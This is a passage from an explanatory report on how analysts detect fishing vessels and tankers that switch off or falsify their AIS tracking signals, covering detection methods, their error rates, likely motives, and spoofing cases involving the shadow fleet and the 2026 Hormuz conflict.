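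Welch and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing many versions of the rule on a set of gaps with labels from exactEarth, a supplier of satellite AIS data. Among gaps labeled as having other causes, the final version wrongly classed 3.72% as disabling (the false-positive rate). Of all the gaps it classed as disabling, 86% had that label (the precision). Applied to AIS data from 2017 to 2019, the rule found 55,368 suspected disabling events. If the precision was the same for those data, nearly 8,000 of these events had other causes.

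The main article does not report recall, the share of labelled disabling events that the rule found, but it can be calculated from the rule's precision of 0.86 and F0.5 score of 0.739. F0.5 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 1.25*PR*/(0.25*P* + *R*), which gives precision more weight. Recall works out at about 47%, so the rule misses roughly half of the disabling events in the test set. This balance suits a study of where disabling is concentrated, where a false accusation does more harm than an omission. But a vessel missing from the dataset may still have switched off its transmitter, and the dataset's total is probably too low even for the waters it covers.

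The rule also needs an up-to-date map of reception. Global Fishing Watch still uses a map whose data ends in 2020, though it acknowledges that satellite reception has improved significantly since then. The map may therefore exclude waters where satellites now receive ships' signals well. The published error rates also come from the earlier period and may not hold for today's data.

### Predicting the next message

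A 12-hour wait is too long for a coastguard that wants to send an aircraft. Bernabé and colleagues tried to shorten it with a neural network that uses a ship's last 25 messages to predict whether satellites will receive another within 10 minutes. Its inputs are the ship's position, speed and distance from port, the time of day and the spacing of the earlier messages. If the network predicts a message and none arrives, the system raises an alert.

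The method is self-supervised, so the training labels come from the data. For any past moment, the record shows whether a message followed within 10 minutes, so nobody has to decide which silences were deliberate. The researchers used about 4 billion messages from 2020, collected by four Norwegian satellites. They left out ships within 5 kilometres of a port, where crews often switch off their transmitters legally. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time, and it stayed almost as accurate through the year when trained only on January's data.

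That accuracy measures how well the network predicts whether a message will arrive, not how often it correctly identifies a switched-off transmitter, as Bernabé and colleagues stress. They tested the network on 4.5 million tracks, half of which were followed by a message within 10 minutes and half by silence. It raised an alert for 8,868 of the 2.25 million silent tracks, or about one in 250. Some of these alerts were presumably due to shutdowns, but others were due to breakdowns or errors by the network, and the researchers had no way to tell how many had each cause.

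In about 1,800 cases the network predicted silence and a message arrived, which can only be an error. If it wrongly predicted a message equally often, about a fifth of the alerts were errors, but there is no guarantee that it did.

Another problem is that the training data include deliberate shutdowns marked as ordinary silences. If crews regularly switch off at the same boundary, a network that receives each ship's position can learn to predict silence there and so raise no alert. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good detector, because a network that correctly predicted every silence, including the deliberate ones, would never raise an alert.

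At least one pattern in the alerts is hard to explain innocently. Around 50 fishing vessels disappeared from AIS next to Argentina's EEZ between 10 and 20 times each during 2020, sometimes for several days, and reappeared near the boundary. They called at Montevideo before and after. A 2021 report by Oceana, a conservation group, described the same behaviour, but it also relied on gaps in AIS, so it doesn't independently confirm what caused them.

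The system can also take longer than 10 minutes to raise an alert, because the satellites pass their data to a ground station in Svalbard once per orbit, which can add up to 96 minutes. An alert within two hours is still much more useful to a patrol than one after 12 hours.

More recent work has mostly tried to add information about what surrounds a gap. *Data-Driven Trajectory Imputation for Vessel Mobility Analysis* (2026), which presents a method for filling gaps in ship tracks, notes that gaps caused by poor coverage are usually short and affect most vessels in an area at once. A ship that disappears alone is therefore more suspicious.

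*DarkVesselNet* (2026) proposes a system that would combine AIS with satellite images. It would record the circumstances of each gap, including receiver coverage, weather, faulty equipment and any legal exemption from carrying AIS, instead of marking missing data as normal or abnormal. Users would also see which evidence triggered an alert. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) tries to match satellite-detected radio emissions from ships to AIS tracks, so that an emission with no matching track would point to a vessel that isn't transmitting AIS. But its test used synthetic radio detections, and *DarkVesselNet* requires labelled gaps only "where available". More gaps with a known cause would help these methods more than another type of network would.

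### Breakdowns and silent seas

All three methods cope fairly well with a transmitter that is always poor. Ford and colleagues compare the vessel with its own record, Welch and colleagues exclude it unless satellites were receiving it well, and Bernabé's network accounts for the long intervals between its recent messages. A transmitter that works perfectly and then breaks is much harder to distinguish from one that was switched off, because in both cases the data show a strong signal followed by nothing. A VMS unit can report that it lost power or that its antenna came loose, but standard AIS data include no comparable reports.

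Later events may help show why a signal disappeared. A signal that returns only after a call at port, where someone could have repaired the transmitter, fits a breakdown better than one that returns in mid-ocean. Equipment failure is also an unlikely explanation if the signal repeatedly disappears at the same line on a chart. But these clues take days or months to appear, so they are of little use for a fast alert.

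The opposite error can occur where nearly all ships switch off their transmitters. Ford and colleagues call this the biggest limitation they foresee, because if every vessel in an area disables its transmitter, the model may learn that silence is normal there. Smoothing across neighbouring waters helps only if ships in those waters keep transmitting. Comparing a ship with others nearby fails too, because a collective switch-off looks like a failed receiver.

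This can happen on a large scale. During the US-Iran conflict in 2026, the trade publication Riviera reported a surge in AIS blackouts across the Middle East Gulf, including the Strait of Hormuz. A model fitted to data from those two months would estimate low reception and classify each new silence as ordinary. A model fitted to the previous year would detect the change but still couldn't distinguish crews hiding out of fear from crews smuggling. Global Fishing Watch's old reception map has an advantage here because its data end in 2020, before the blackouts. The best reference period is recent enough to reflect current satellites but earlier than the behaviour under investigation, and in some waters there may be no such period.

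### Short gaps and crowded coasts

These methods mostly cannot identify disabling that lasts only a few hours. The Welch rule excludes gaps under 12 hours. Ford's model responds most strongly to gaps of 10 to 12 hours and more weakly to shorter ones. Bernabé's network can flag a silence after 10 minutes, but nobody has shown what share of these alerts are shutdowns. Global Fishing Watch records every gap of six hours or more, calling each a "naive gap" until it passes the other filters, but considers gaps under 12 hours too unreliable to attribute to disabling. Where a shore station gives near-continuous reception, a short silence can be stronger evidence of disabling, provided the station was working.

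Near the coast, whether a gap means a switched-off transmitter or a lost signal depends largely on local conditions. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) describes a ship whose signal disappeared for 23 hours near Anegasaki, on the bay's eastern shore, before the ship went on to a berth at Kawasaki. Receivers cover the bay unevenly, and some crews switch off their transmitters while moored, although they are required to leave them on. Either could cause a gap that long. At a later stop, the ship's static reports arrived every 40 minutes on average. If the ship sent them every six minutes, as required, the receivers missed more than four in five.

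The Welch rule avoids such cases by leaving out everything within 50 nautical miles of land, including all territorial waters. That makes the rule more accurate but of little help against illegal fishing near shore. Global Fishing Watch suggests that analysts might relax the distance limit slightly if they accept less certain results. It also warns that many of the longest gaps, some lasting months, probably occurred because satellites lost a ship's signal as it approached port and the crew then switched off the transmitter on arrival.

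Volunteers run many of the shore receivers that supply free AIS data, and these stations are not always running. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025), a study of the Baltic, does not distinguish deliberate gaps from accidental ones. It fills them with the most plausible route or assumes that the ship was moored. According to the study, further research is needed to determine whether existing detection methods work reliably on volunteers' data.

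### Who decides what a gap was

Calculating an error rate requires someone to establish what caused the gaps in the test set. exactEarth did this for the Welch rule. If the company's analysts identified disabling by the same signs as the rule, such as a strong signal that suddenly stops, the rule's precision of 0.86 mainly shows that it reproduces their judgement. The figure would be much stronger evidence that the rule detects disabling if the analysts had confirmed the causes independently, for example through crew admissions or equipment inspections. A vendor's labels may also over-represent the vessels and waters that interest its customers.

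Other researchers can't easily check Welch and colleagues' results. A year after they were published, Bernabé and colleagues wrote that no shared labelled dataset of deliberate shutdowns existed, which made it very difficult to compare methods fairly. Researchers could test methods on artificial gaps instead, where the cause is known, but nobody on a ship chose to make those gaps. They could also use court cases, but these only include crews that were caught, who may have been the careless ones.

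Governments could supply better labels from records their officials can already consult. For large ships, these include masters' log entries about switch-offs. For fishing boats, an agency could compare AIS and VMS records. If a boat's VMS unit reports normally through a day of AIS silence, in waters where satellites are receiving other boats' AIS signals, the boat did not sink or lose all power, and poor reception is unlikely. Either the AIS set failed or someone turned it off, probably, and an inspector can test the set when the boat next comes into port.

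## Why ships switch off

Crews rarely explain why they switch off AIS, so researchers infer the reasons from where it happens and what else goes on there. Welch and colleagues did this for 55,368 suspected disabling events that their rule found in AIS data from 2017 to 2019. The events came from 5,269 radio identities and 101 flag states. The study covered waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore, where over 40% of fishing vessels had at least one suspected event.

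Together, these gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the time that fishing vessels with AIS spent in those waters. The upper figure amounts to nearly 5 million hours. The lower figure caps gaps at two weeks, which removes about half of the hidden time, and is safer because many of the longest gaps probably include time in port.

| | Suspected disabling events | Share of time at sea hidden |
|---|---|---|
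| **By gear** | | |
| Drifting longlines | 18,641 | 2.0–4.6% |
| Squid jiggers | 16,021 | 5.0–7.2% |
| Tuna purse seines | 8,620 | 10.7–20.6% |
| Trawlers | 7,913 | 3.5–5.0% |
| Other gear | 4,173 | 2.0–4.0% |
| **By flag** | | |
| China | 15,624 | 3.0–5.4% |
| Taiwan ("Chinese Taipei" in the data) | 12,867 | 3.8–6.3% |
| Spain | 4,100 | 6.5–13.8% |
| United States | 3,543 | 4.7–8.3% |
| Other flags | 19,234 | 2.5–5.0% |

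Longliners, which trail long lines of baited hooks, have the most switch-off events, but tuna purse seiners spend by far the largest share of their time with AIS off. The counts also depend on which vessels carry AIS. Vessels from richer countries are more likely to carry it, and a boat without a transmitter can't switch one off, so a low count doesn't prove good behaviour.

About 40% of the hidden hours were in four hot spots next to Argentina's EEZ (16%), in the north-west Pacific (13%), next to West African EEZs (8%) and near Alaska (3%). Experts already suspected widespread IUU fishing in all of these except Alaska, whose fisheries are among the most closely managed in the world. In the north-west Pacific, earlier research cited by Welch and colleagues estimated that Chinese vessels did not report more than half of their chub mackerel catch, and found suspected disabling on more than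 half of the vessels.

### Comparing places with and without disabling

To look for motives, Welch and colleagues divided the sea into cells a quarter of a degree across, about 28 kilometres at the equator. They compared the cells that had at least one suspected disabling event in the three years with an equal number of randomly chosen cells that had fishing but no such event. They then tested which features of a place best separated the two groups.

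The researchers tried eight factors that might explain why ships switch off their tracking. Four concern human activity: distance to shore (a stand-in for distance to the boundary of an exclusive economic zone), distance to reported pirate attacks, distance to marine protected areas, and the hours that refrigerated cargo ships spent loitering nearby. The other four are properties of the water used as signs of good fishing: temperature, how much the temperature varies, the strength of eddies, and the amount of chlorophyll, the green pigment in plankton.

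The statistical method, called boosted regression trees, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts the cells with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell is within a certain distance of shore, and each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Welch and colleagues fitted one model to all fleets and one to each of the four main gear types. On average, the models ranked a cell with disabling above one without 83% of the time.

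Each of the eight features gets a "relative importance" score, which measures how much it helped the model separate the cells. The scores add up to 100% by design. Loitering by cargo ships scores 49% in the model for all fleets, but that doesn't mean 49% of crews switched off to hide a transfer of catch.

The method also has a weakness that affects several of the motives. A cell counts as having disabling if it had even one event in three years, and the eight features don't include the amount of fishing in the cell. The published totals imply about one suspected event for every 60 vessel-days at sea. If every crew switched off at that rate everywhere, a cell with 10 vessel-days of traffic would have a 15% chance of at least one event, and a cell with 200 would have a 97% chance. Cargo ships gather where fishing boats are, and fishing boats gather over productive water, so part of the link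 between these features and disabling may reflect the amount of fishing traffic.

### Hidden transfers of catch

Fishing boats far from port often transfer their catch to a refrigerated cargo ship. This is called transshipment, and it saves fuel and time. It can also mix illegally caught fish with the legal catch before anyone inspects either, and it lets a boat avoid port, where inspectors might board it.

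Loitering by these cargo ships was the strongest predictor of disabling in the models for all fleets and for squid jiggers (37%), boats that catch squid on lines of moving lures. Disabling was most common where cargo ships had loitered for 1,000 to 10,000 hours, whereas most fishing was where they had loitered for 100 hours or less. More than half of the squid jiggers' suspected switch-offs happened close enough to a loitering cargo ship for a transfer to be possible. Loitering mattered much less for tuna purse seiners. Welch and colleagues suggest this is because they face stricter rules on transshipment and on carrying observers.

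Two ships being close enough to transfer catch does not establish that they did so, and in one case where there was other evidence, the transfer was legal. A fishing vessel had switched off its own AIS but left a beacon broadcasting on its fishing gear, presumably fitted to avoid losing the gear. The beacon's track showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship, and the vessel's flag state confirmed that they transferred catch. The regional fisheries bodies had authorised both ships to transship there. The crew therefore had no illegal transfer to hide, though it may have had another reason to switch off AIS, such as hiding its fishing ground.

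### Crossing a boundary

Distance to shore was the strongest feature in the model for drifting longliners (33%). Their suspected disabling peaked at or just beyond 200 nautical miles, where most exclusive economic zones (EEZs) end. Purse seiners and squid jiggers showed the same peak, though distance to shore had less influence in their models (10% and 7%). More than 96% of the events near an EEZ boundary were next to a foreign country's zone.

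Good fishing grounds often lie just outside these boundaries, so some of the peak comes from crowding. Welch and colleagues therefore compared each zone's share of the disabling with its share of the fishing. The waters next to the zones of Argentina, Russia and Peru had more disabling than the fishing there would explain, and Argentina's boundary accounted for more than 47% of the events in this comparison. Vessels flagged to China and Spain also had more disabling near boundaries than their fishing would explain. Disabling was about twice as likely as fishing activity would suggest in and around zones claimed by two countries, such as the waters of the Kuril Islands, which Russia and Japan dispute. It may be unclear who should enforce the rules in disputed waters.

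This comparison handles the traffic problem better than the regression does, and it makes illegal crossings the most plausible explanation for part of the pattern. Two arrests are consistent with that explanation. The fishing vessel Oyang 77 disabled its AIS nine times next to Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it. The coast guard escorted it to port, where it faced a charge of fishing illegally in Argentine waters. The Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668 disabled its AIS twice on the high seas outside the zone, and the coast guard later captured it on the same grounds.

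But it was the coast guard that established where the Oyang 77 had been fishing. The ship's earlier silences look suspicious in hindsight, but nobody outside the ship knows what happened during them. The two cases are known because the vessels were caught, so they don't show how often a silence at the boundary hides poaching. Many coastal countries also let foreign boats fish in their zones under unpublished agreements, so outsiders often can't tell which boats had permission to cross.

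In a preliminary analysis, Welch and colleagues found no relationship between disabling and protected areas that ban fishing, and so no sign that ships switch off to poach there. Their data exclude coastal waters, however, so this result does not cover reserves close to land.

### Hiding from rivals

Chlorophyll was the strongest feature for trawlers (50%) and also mattered for purse seiners (20%) and longliners (13%). These fleets disabled AIS more often in highly productive water, while fishing in general was spread over moderately productive water. Trawlers have reason to keep a good spot secret because they work mainly on the continental shelves, where many boats compete for a small area.

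Poachers and law-abiding crews who want to keep their fishing grounds secret both seek productive water, so chlorophyll levels can't be used to tell them apart. The Alaskan hot spot is more informative because US trawlers caused it, and US authorities can still follow them by VMS when their AIS is off. Switching off AIS would therefore be of little use for fishing illegally but very useful for protecting a fishing ground.

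Alaska also shows why the share of time a fleet spends silent is a poor measure of illegal fishing. US vessels hid 4.7–8.3% of their time at sea and Chinese vessels hid 3.0–5.4%, so ranking fleets this way would make the closely supervised US fleet look like the worse offender.

### Fear of pirates

In the model of switch-offs, distance to reported pirate attacks was the strongest feature for tuna purse seiners (22%), just ahead of chlorophyll. Their switch-offs clustered near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea and became rarer farther from the attacks, but their fishing did not decline with distance. Piracy may help explain why purse seiners spend so much of their time hidden, though the model includes several other features.

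Welch and colleagues cite an estimate that West Africa also loses up to $2.3 billion a year to illegal fishing. A purse seiner that goes silent there could be hiding from pirates, the coastal state or both, and its AIS track would look the same in each case.

That problem affects all four motives. The models compare places, so they can show that disabling is concentrated near cargo ships or boundaries, but not why a particular crew switched off or whether it broke a law. Welch and colleagues say they cannot confirm which events were illegal. NOAA's law enforcement office helped pay for the research, which NOAA Fisheries (the National Marine Fisheries Service) describes as "not definitive evidence that vessels acted illegally".

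### Most silence in the northeast Pacific is technical

*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) counted all tracking gaps of more than 12 hours from 2017 to 2022, whatever their cause. The gaps hid 6–19% of fishing vessel activity. The paper attributed 11–16% of this hidden activity to ships disabling their trackers and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. Disabling therefore hid between about 0.7% and 3% of all fishing vessel activity.

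The true share of gaps caused by disabling is probably higher, because the study used the same cautious rule as the global one and counted any switch-off the rule missed as technical. Even so, disabling would have to be several times more common than estimated to cause most of the gaps. US vessels accounted for more than 80% of the observed activity, and their government can usually follow them by VMS.

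The researchers also tried to use AIS disabling to find unreported catches. They mapped where non-US vessels with disabled AIS overlapped with blue and mako shark habitat, and compared the map with shark catches reported to the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific. Overlap and reported catches matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60, but in seven areas the overlap was high and reported catches were low. If the usual relationship held there, vessels caught some 30,000 to 48,000 sharks that nobody reported.

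Mexican vessels accounted for 90% of the overlap in those seven areas, where Mexico reported a total of four sharks. But Mexico has not reported its longline shark catch by location since the 1980s, so the figures would be missing even if every boat had kept its AIS on. They are therefore poor evidence that crews switched off AIS to hide shark catches. Welch and colleagues add that some silent vessels may have been travelling or transferring catch, and that their estimates are probably too high.

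### Merchant ships in a war zone

Merchant ships also switch off to avoid attack, and in 2026 they did so on a large scale. The US-Israeli war on Iran began in late February and made the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, dangerous for shipping. One early case was the tanker Pola, which Argus Media traced with data from the tracking firm Kpler. Its last signal east of the strait came late on 2 March, while it was heading for Sohar in Oman. It next appeared off Dubai, west of the strait.

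More ships switched off their signals after drones hit a gas carrier and two oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz on 6 and 7 July. On 8 July, 36% of ships crossed without a signal, compared with an average of 21% for the month until then (Carpenter, Lin and Eqbali, *Strait of Hormuz oil traffic steady after attacks as IMO urges caution*, 2026). For tankers alone, the share rose from 42% to 55% to nearly 70% over three weeks, ending with the week of 13–19 July (Lloyd's List Intelligence, *Strait of Hormuz Brief*, 2026).

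The timing suggests that ships switched off out of fear, but some had another possible motive. The United States responded to the July attacks by withdrawing sanctions relief on Iranian oil sales and bringing back a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Ships in the Iranian trade therefore had a new reason to hide at the same time as everyone else.

Figures for the following week help to separate the two. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 39 crossings on 20–26 July and could not trace 70% of them by AIS. Of the 22 crossings by ships without links to Iran, 21 were dark. The share must have been lower among Iran-linked ships, which had sanctions and a blockade to evade. The count was preliminary, and analysts often identify dark crossings late, so the difference may have narrowed since. But it is hard to see why mainstream ships would turn off AIS except because of danger. IMO's guidelines allow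 a master to do so when the ship is in danger, and BIMCO, a shipping trade association, advises that a missing signal alone does not prove wrongdoing, as Cyprus Mail's *More than half of Hormuz tanker routes remain a mystery* (2026) notes.

How often tankers went dark also varied with their cargo. Between 14 July and early August, 79% of crude oil tankers crossed dark, compared with 50% of tankers carrying refined products, according to figures from the shipping data firm Signal Group published in Cyprus Mail.

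The evidence is less clear in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement threatens ships at the Bab el-Mandeb strait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Στενά του Ορμούζ* (2026) reports that Kpler counted 28 dark crossings out of 301 there in the week of 2–8 November, or about 9%. There were no new attacks that week, so we would expect a lower share if ships switch off out of fear. However, Lloyd's List's *Piracy & Security* page carried a report that container ships made half of their October passages with AIS off. Container lines may be much more cautious than other owners, or the two companies may count dark crossings differently.

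MarineLink's *Gulf Oil Producers Build Tanker Fleet as Security Risks Mount Around Hormuz* describes a report by the maritime analytics firm Windward, which found that Gulf state oil companies had gathered nearly 230 tankers by autumn to export their crude. Many sail through Hormuz with AIS off and then pass their cargo to other tankers off Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Sanctions evaders have long combined the same two practices, but this traffic is lawful, and Windward attributes the companies' use of them with AIS off to safety and security concerns.

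Whether a ship breaks a rule by hiding in the strait also depends on whose rules apply. Iran has set up an authority to manage crossings and has published a list of ships it calls "banned". Lloyd's List Intelligence reported in September that at least seven of them had crossed anyway. Many ships follow the coast of Oman instead of the corridor Iran prescribes. Iran claims the authority to regulate these ships and is also the likely attacker if they are attacked.

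Switching off AIS may not have protected ships much. Stockwell and Elsebai report in *Iranian attacks in the Strait of Hormuz at the highest* that UKMTO, the British navy's trade monitoring centre, received reports of more than 30 attacks in October, the highest monthly total of the war. Iranian forces also watch ships with drones and hail them by radio, so they don't depend on AIS to find a target. But a fair test would need to compare the attack rates of silent and broadcasting ships, which the published totals don't separate.

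AIS showed outsiders almost none of the traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational body that warns merchant ships of threats, reported no crossings visible on AIS by cargo ships above 1,000 deadweight tonnes between 19 and 21 November. Over the same three days, US naval data showed about 38 crossings a day with American assistance, according to Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise*. Like the Alaskan trawlers, these ships were dark to the public while a government knew where they were. UKMTO cautions that it can't independently verify all the movements the US reports, according to Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*. But oil did reach the market, with Gulf exports in November at more than 80% of their pre-war level, according to preliminary tanker-tracking data in Ghaddar and Adomaitis, *Gulf oil exports edge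 down in November*.

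## False positions and borrowed identities

Spoofing means sending a false position or identity. It is harder to detect than a ship switching off its transponder, because the track has no gap and an analyst has to notice that part of it can't be true. Once found, spoofing is usually better evidence of intent, because receivers often miss genuine messages but rarely generate a plausible false voyage by accident. Still, some ships appear in the wrong place through no fault of their crews.

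### How ships come to appear in the wrong place

Sometimes the ship sends the false position itself. On 19 September 2023 reporters off southern Greece saw two old tankers, the Turba and the Simba, lying side by side while one pumped oil into the other. Tracking systems showed the Turba more than four miles from its real position, according to Bloomberg's *Fake Coordinates and Tanker Tricks Expose Shadowy Russian Oil Trade* (2023).

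A ship can also report its true position under another vessel's identity, so the map shows a real voyage under the wrong name. If two ships swap identities, each one's voyage continues under the other's name.

In other cases a third party invents the track. AIS messages carry no proof of origin, so someone ashore or on another vessel can send them in a ship's name without its crew knowing. An analyst who finds a false position therefore has to ask who sent it before blaming the crew.

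Satellite navigation interference, through jamming or false signals, can also make a ship with an honest crew report a wrong position. The AIS set takes its position from a satellite navigation receiver and broadcasts any error in it. The tanker Pate began to send unusual navigation data after it entered the Baltic in June, and The Insider's *Russian electronic warfare disrupts navigation on one of its own "shadow fleet" tankers* attributed this to Russian jamming. An analyst might easily have suspected the crew, because the Pate carries Russian oil and flies the flag of Sierra Leone. Interference tends to affect every ship in an area at once, whereas ships near one that is spoofing usually have normal tracks.

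A state could also use interference to hide particular ships. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian Navy spokesman Dmytro Pletenchuk said in January that Russia distorts satellite navigation to obscure the routes of sanctioned tankers. Ukraine is at war with Russia and attacks these tankers, so his claim needs independent support. If he is right, a tanker could benefit from a false position that its crew did nothing to create.

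### The shadow fleet and its disputed size

Most tankers that investigators catch spoofing belong to the shadow fleet that carries sanctioned oil. Its ships are about 20 years old on average, compared with 13 for oil tankers in general, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia controls 1 in 5 "shadow fleet" oil tankers worldwide* (2025).

These ships often hide a ship-to-ship transfer, in which one tanker pumps its cargo into another at sea. Such transfers are a normal part of the oil trade, but they can also disguise where the oil came from when a sanctioned tanker passes its cargo to an unsanctioned one for delivery. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, has tracked tankers not under US sanctions disabling or falsifying their AIS in Nakhodka Bay, in Russia's far east, while they take oil from US-sanctioned ships. They then carry the oil to China. Transfers at sea have doubled in frequency over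 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The U.S. is hunting the shadow fleet*.

Estimates of the shadow fleet's size differ widely. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* gives several, including one by the shipbroker BRS. The Wikipedia article *Russian shadow fleet* cites a catalogue kept by the Ukrainian government. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) gives the number of vessels the European Union has listed, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports Windward's estimate.

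| Estimate | Date | Ships | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate cited by Atlantic Council | Before December 2022 | 200 | Shadow vessels before Russia turned to them on a large scale |
| Later estimate cited by Atlantic Council | November 2023 | More than 1,600 | Tankers that had worked in the "opaque market" at any time since January 2021 |
| BRS | August 2025 | 1,140 | Oil tankers in the shadow fleet |
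| Ukrainian government | February 2026 | 1,337 | Ships in its catalogue |
| European Union | April 2026 | 632 | Ships it has formally listed |
| Windward | October 2026 | 1,229 | Ships above 20,000 deadweight tonnes (a measure of the load a ship can carry) |

Much of the difference comes from what each source counts. The figure of 1,600 covers nearly three years and includes ships that may since have been scrapped or returned to ordinary trade. Windward leaves out small tankers. The EU's number depends on how fast its governments agree to add new names. So the fall from 1,600 to 1,140 isn't evidence that the fleet shrank.

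The definitions differ too. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, counts only ships with no owner, manager or flag from the G7 countries and their partners, and no insurance from the main international group of marine insurers. Beefeater Fella (2026) explains in *The Shadow Fleet*, a pseudonymous newsletter, that this test is narrow. IMO's Resolution A.1192(33) is much broader and includes ships that evade safety rules or avoid insurance costs. Lloyd's List includes any tanker whose deceptive practices indicate that it helps move sanctioned oil from Iran, Russia or Venezuela. It also includes tankers that are under sanctions for that trade or linked to a company that is.

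Under Lloyd's List's definition, a tanker can count as a shadow tanker because it falsified its AIS data, so the common claim that shadow tankers often falsify AIS data is partly circular. The KSE test avoids this problem because it uses ownership and insurance, which analysts can check without looking at a ship's track.

Even an agreed count of ships wouldn't show how much oil the fleet carries. BRS's 1,140 ships made up more than 18% of the world's tankers, but Kpler put the shadow fleet's share of crude oil flows in 2025 at 6–7%. Both figures can be right, because a ship count treats a small tanker that works occasionally the same as a supertanker in constant use.

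### Checking a reported position

Global Fishing Watch investigated the Kapitan Schemilkin, a 138-metre fuel tanker whose AIS showed it sailing in circles in Greek waters during two separate periods in 2022. Radar images from the European Space Agency showed that it wasn't there. During the first period, from May to July, a vessel of the same size with no AIS signal was moored near Malta. In August, photographs showed one at a power station's mooring in Northern Cyprus. STL.News' *How a Russian oil tanker tried to conceal its location*, a republished Financial Times report, adds that the ship had at various points announced voyages to Malta and Northern Cyprus over AIS, so it broadcast its real destinations along with false positions. According to Global Fishing Watch's article, which GeoGarage (2022) reposted, this was the first time anyone had detected a Russian-flagged tanker broadcasting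 false coordinates.

The receiver's location provided another clue. Satellites sometimes picked up the tanker's signal while over the wrong part of the Mediterranean for its reported position. An antenna can only receive signals from ships within its range, so each message limits where the sender could have been, whatever position the message contains.

This check is much better at catching large position errors than small ones. A satellite at 600 kilometres can receive ships up to about *R* = 2,600 kilometres away. Suppose a ship reports a position *d* kilometres from its true one, and the satellite is equally likely to be anywhere within range of the ship. If *d* is much smaller than *R*, the share of messages that the satellite could not have received from the reported position is roughly 2*d*/(π*R*). For a false position 800 kilometres away, that is about 20%. A single message would probably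 not expose the ship, but over 20 separate satellite passes the chance of at least one contradiction is about 99%. Bloomberg caught the Turba because its reporters were there, but the ship's reported position was about 7 kilometres out, so the chance of a contradiction over 20 passes would be only 3%.

The tanker Tina 5 reported that it was loading off Angola in September and October 2022. Satellites and shore antennas received its signal along a route across the Atlantic to Venezuela, where TankerTrackers.com, a service that follows oil shipments, photographed it, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Angola and Venezuela are nearly 9,000 kilometres apart, too far for any satellite to be within range of both.

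Analysts can also check whether the heading, course and speed in a ship's AIS messages are consistent with one another. A tanker making 12 knots across a 2-knot current moves about 9 degrees off the direction its bow points. A 60-degree difference makes no physical sense at that speed, though it is quite possible when a ship is barely moving. Lloyd's List's *Spoofing tanker completes Russia cargo STS with sanctions-linked suezmaxes* concluded that the supertanker Atila's position was false because its AIS signals gave an improbable speed and course while it took on Russian crude from two other tankers off Morocco.

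A track that crosses land is another warning sign, but only if the ship reported positions on the land itself. Mapping software often draws a straight line between the last position before a gap and the first one after it, and that line can cross a peninsula even if every reported position is true.

None of these checks is conclusive in every case.

| Check | Sign of a false report | Possible innocent cause |
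|---|---|---|
| Speed between positions | The ship would have to move impossibly fast | Satellite navigation interference, or two ships using one number by mistake |
| Heading against course | The bow points far from the direction of travel at normal speed | A faulty compass or interference |
| Receiver's location | An antenna picked up a message that claims to come from beyond its range | Unusual weather that extends radio range, or an error in the receiver's records |
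| Duplicate identity | One number appears in two places at once | A mistyped or reused number |
| Satellite image | No ship is at the reported position | An image from the wrong time, or one too coarse to show the ship |

Interference appears more than once in the table because most of these checks can detect that a position is wrong but not whether the crew falsified it. A ship's heading usually comes from a compass that needs no satellites, so when interference corrupts the position, heading and course disagree even when the crew is honest. An analyst has to look at other ships nearby to tell interference from falsification.

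### The Pirop in two places

On 27 August 2026 the Russian oil tanker Pirop broadcast a position near the Bosphorus, the strait that leads out of the Black Sea, while also reporting that it was about 800 kilometres away, off the coast of Turkey. According to LB.ua, the Financial Times published the case in October, based on work by Ollie Ballinger, who tracks the shadow fleet at University College London.

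At a typical speed of 15 knots, the Pirop would have needed 29 hours to sail between the two positions, so at least one was false. The distance alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't prove deceit, because two ships with the same identity number would look the same on a map.

The wider pattern makes an honest error unlikely. Ballinger found at least 12 tankers under sanctions that had sent false, unchanging positions from hundreds of kilometres away, and six of them appeared in two places at once. A real ship at anchor swings with the wind and current, so its coordinates shift slightly. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN, several of these tankers sent exactly the same coordinates, which never shifted. The false reports all gave the same time, 08:13 UTC. Ballinger concluded that the ships used identical devices, which suggests that someone coordinated them.

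The double positions were most common when tankers passed through the Bosphorus, where Turkey requires ships to broadcast. The tankers briefly sent their real positions in the strait, while a second, fixed position near its entrance stayed on the map. Searching for gaps in the broadcasts would have missed this, and so would checking only whether each ship was broadcasting when the law required it.

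### Ships that use another ship's name

The New Konk, a tanker that supplied North Korea, used borrowed identities for years. It was built in Japan in 1991 and had worked for South Korean firms before a 2019 photograph showed it transferring oil at sea to another ship, the Vifine. The firms that owned the two ships shared an address in Hong Kong. In October 2019, the New Konk stopped using its own identity numbers, according to *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026).

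In 2020 the New Konk broadcast the number of another ship in the North Korean trade, the Mouson 328. United Nations sanctions monitors identified it from satellite images, which showed a vessel with the New Konk's shape and dimensions where the "Mouson 328" was broadcasting. A search for duplicate numbers would have found nothing, because the real Mouson 328 had switched to a new number. The New Konk later went to a Chinese shipyard, where its deck was repainted from red to green, and it took the name F.Lonline and another new number. Repainting doesn't change the length of a ship's hull or the layout of its deck, so these are more reliable than colour for identifying it.

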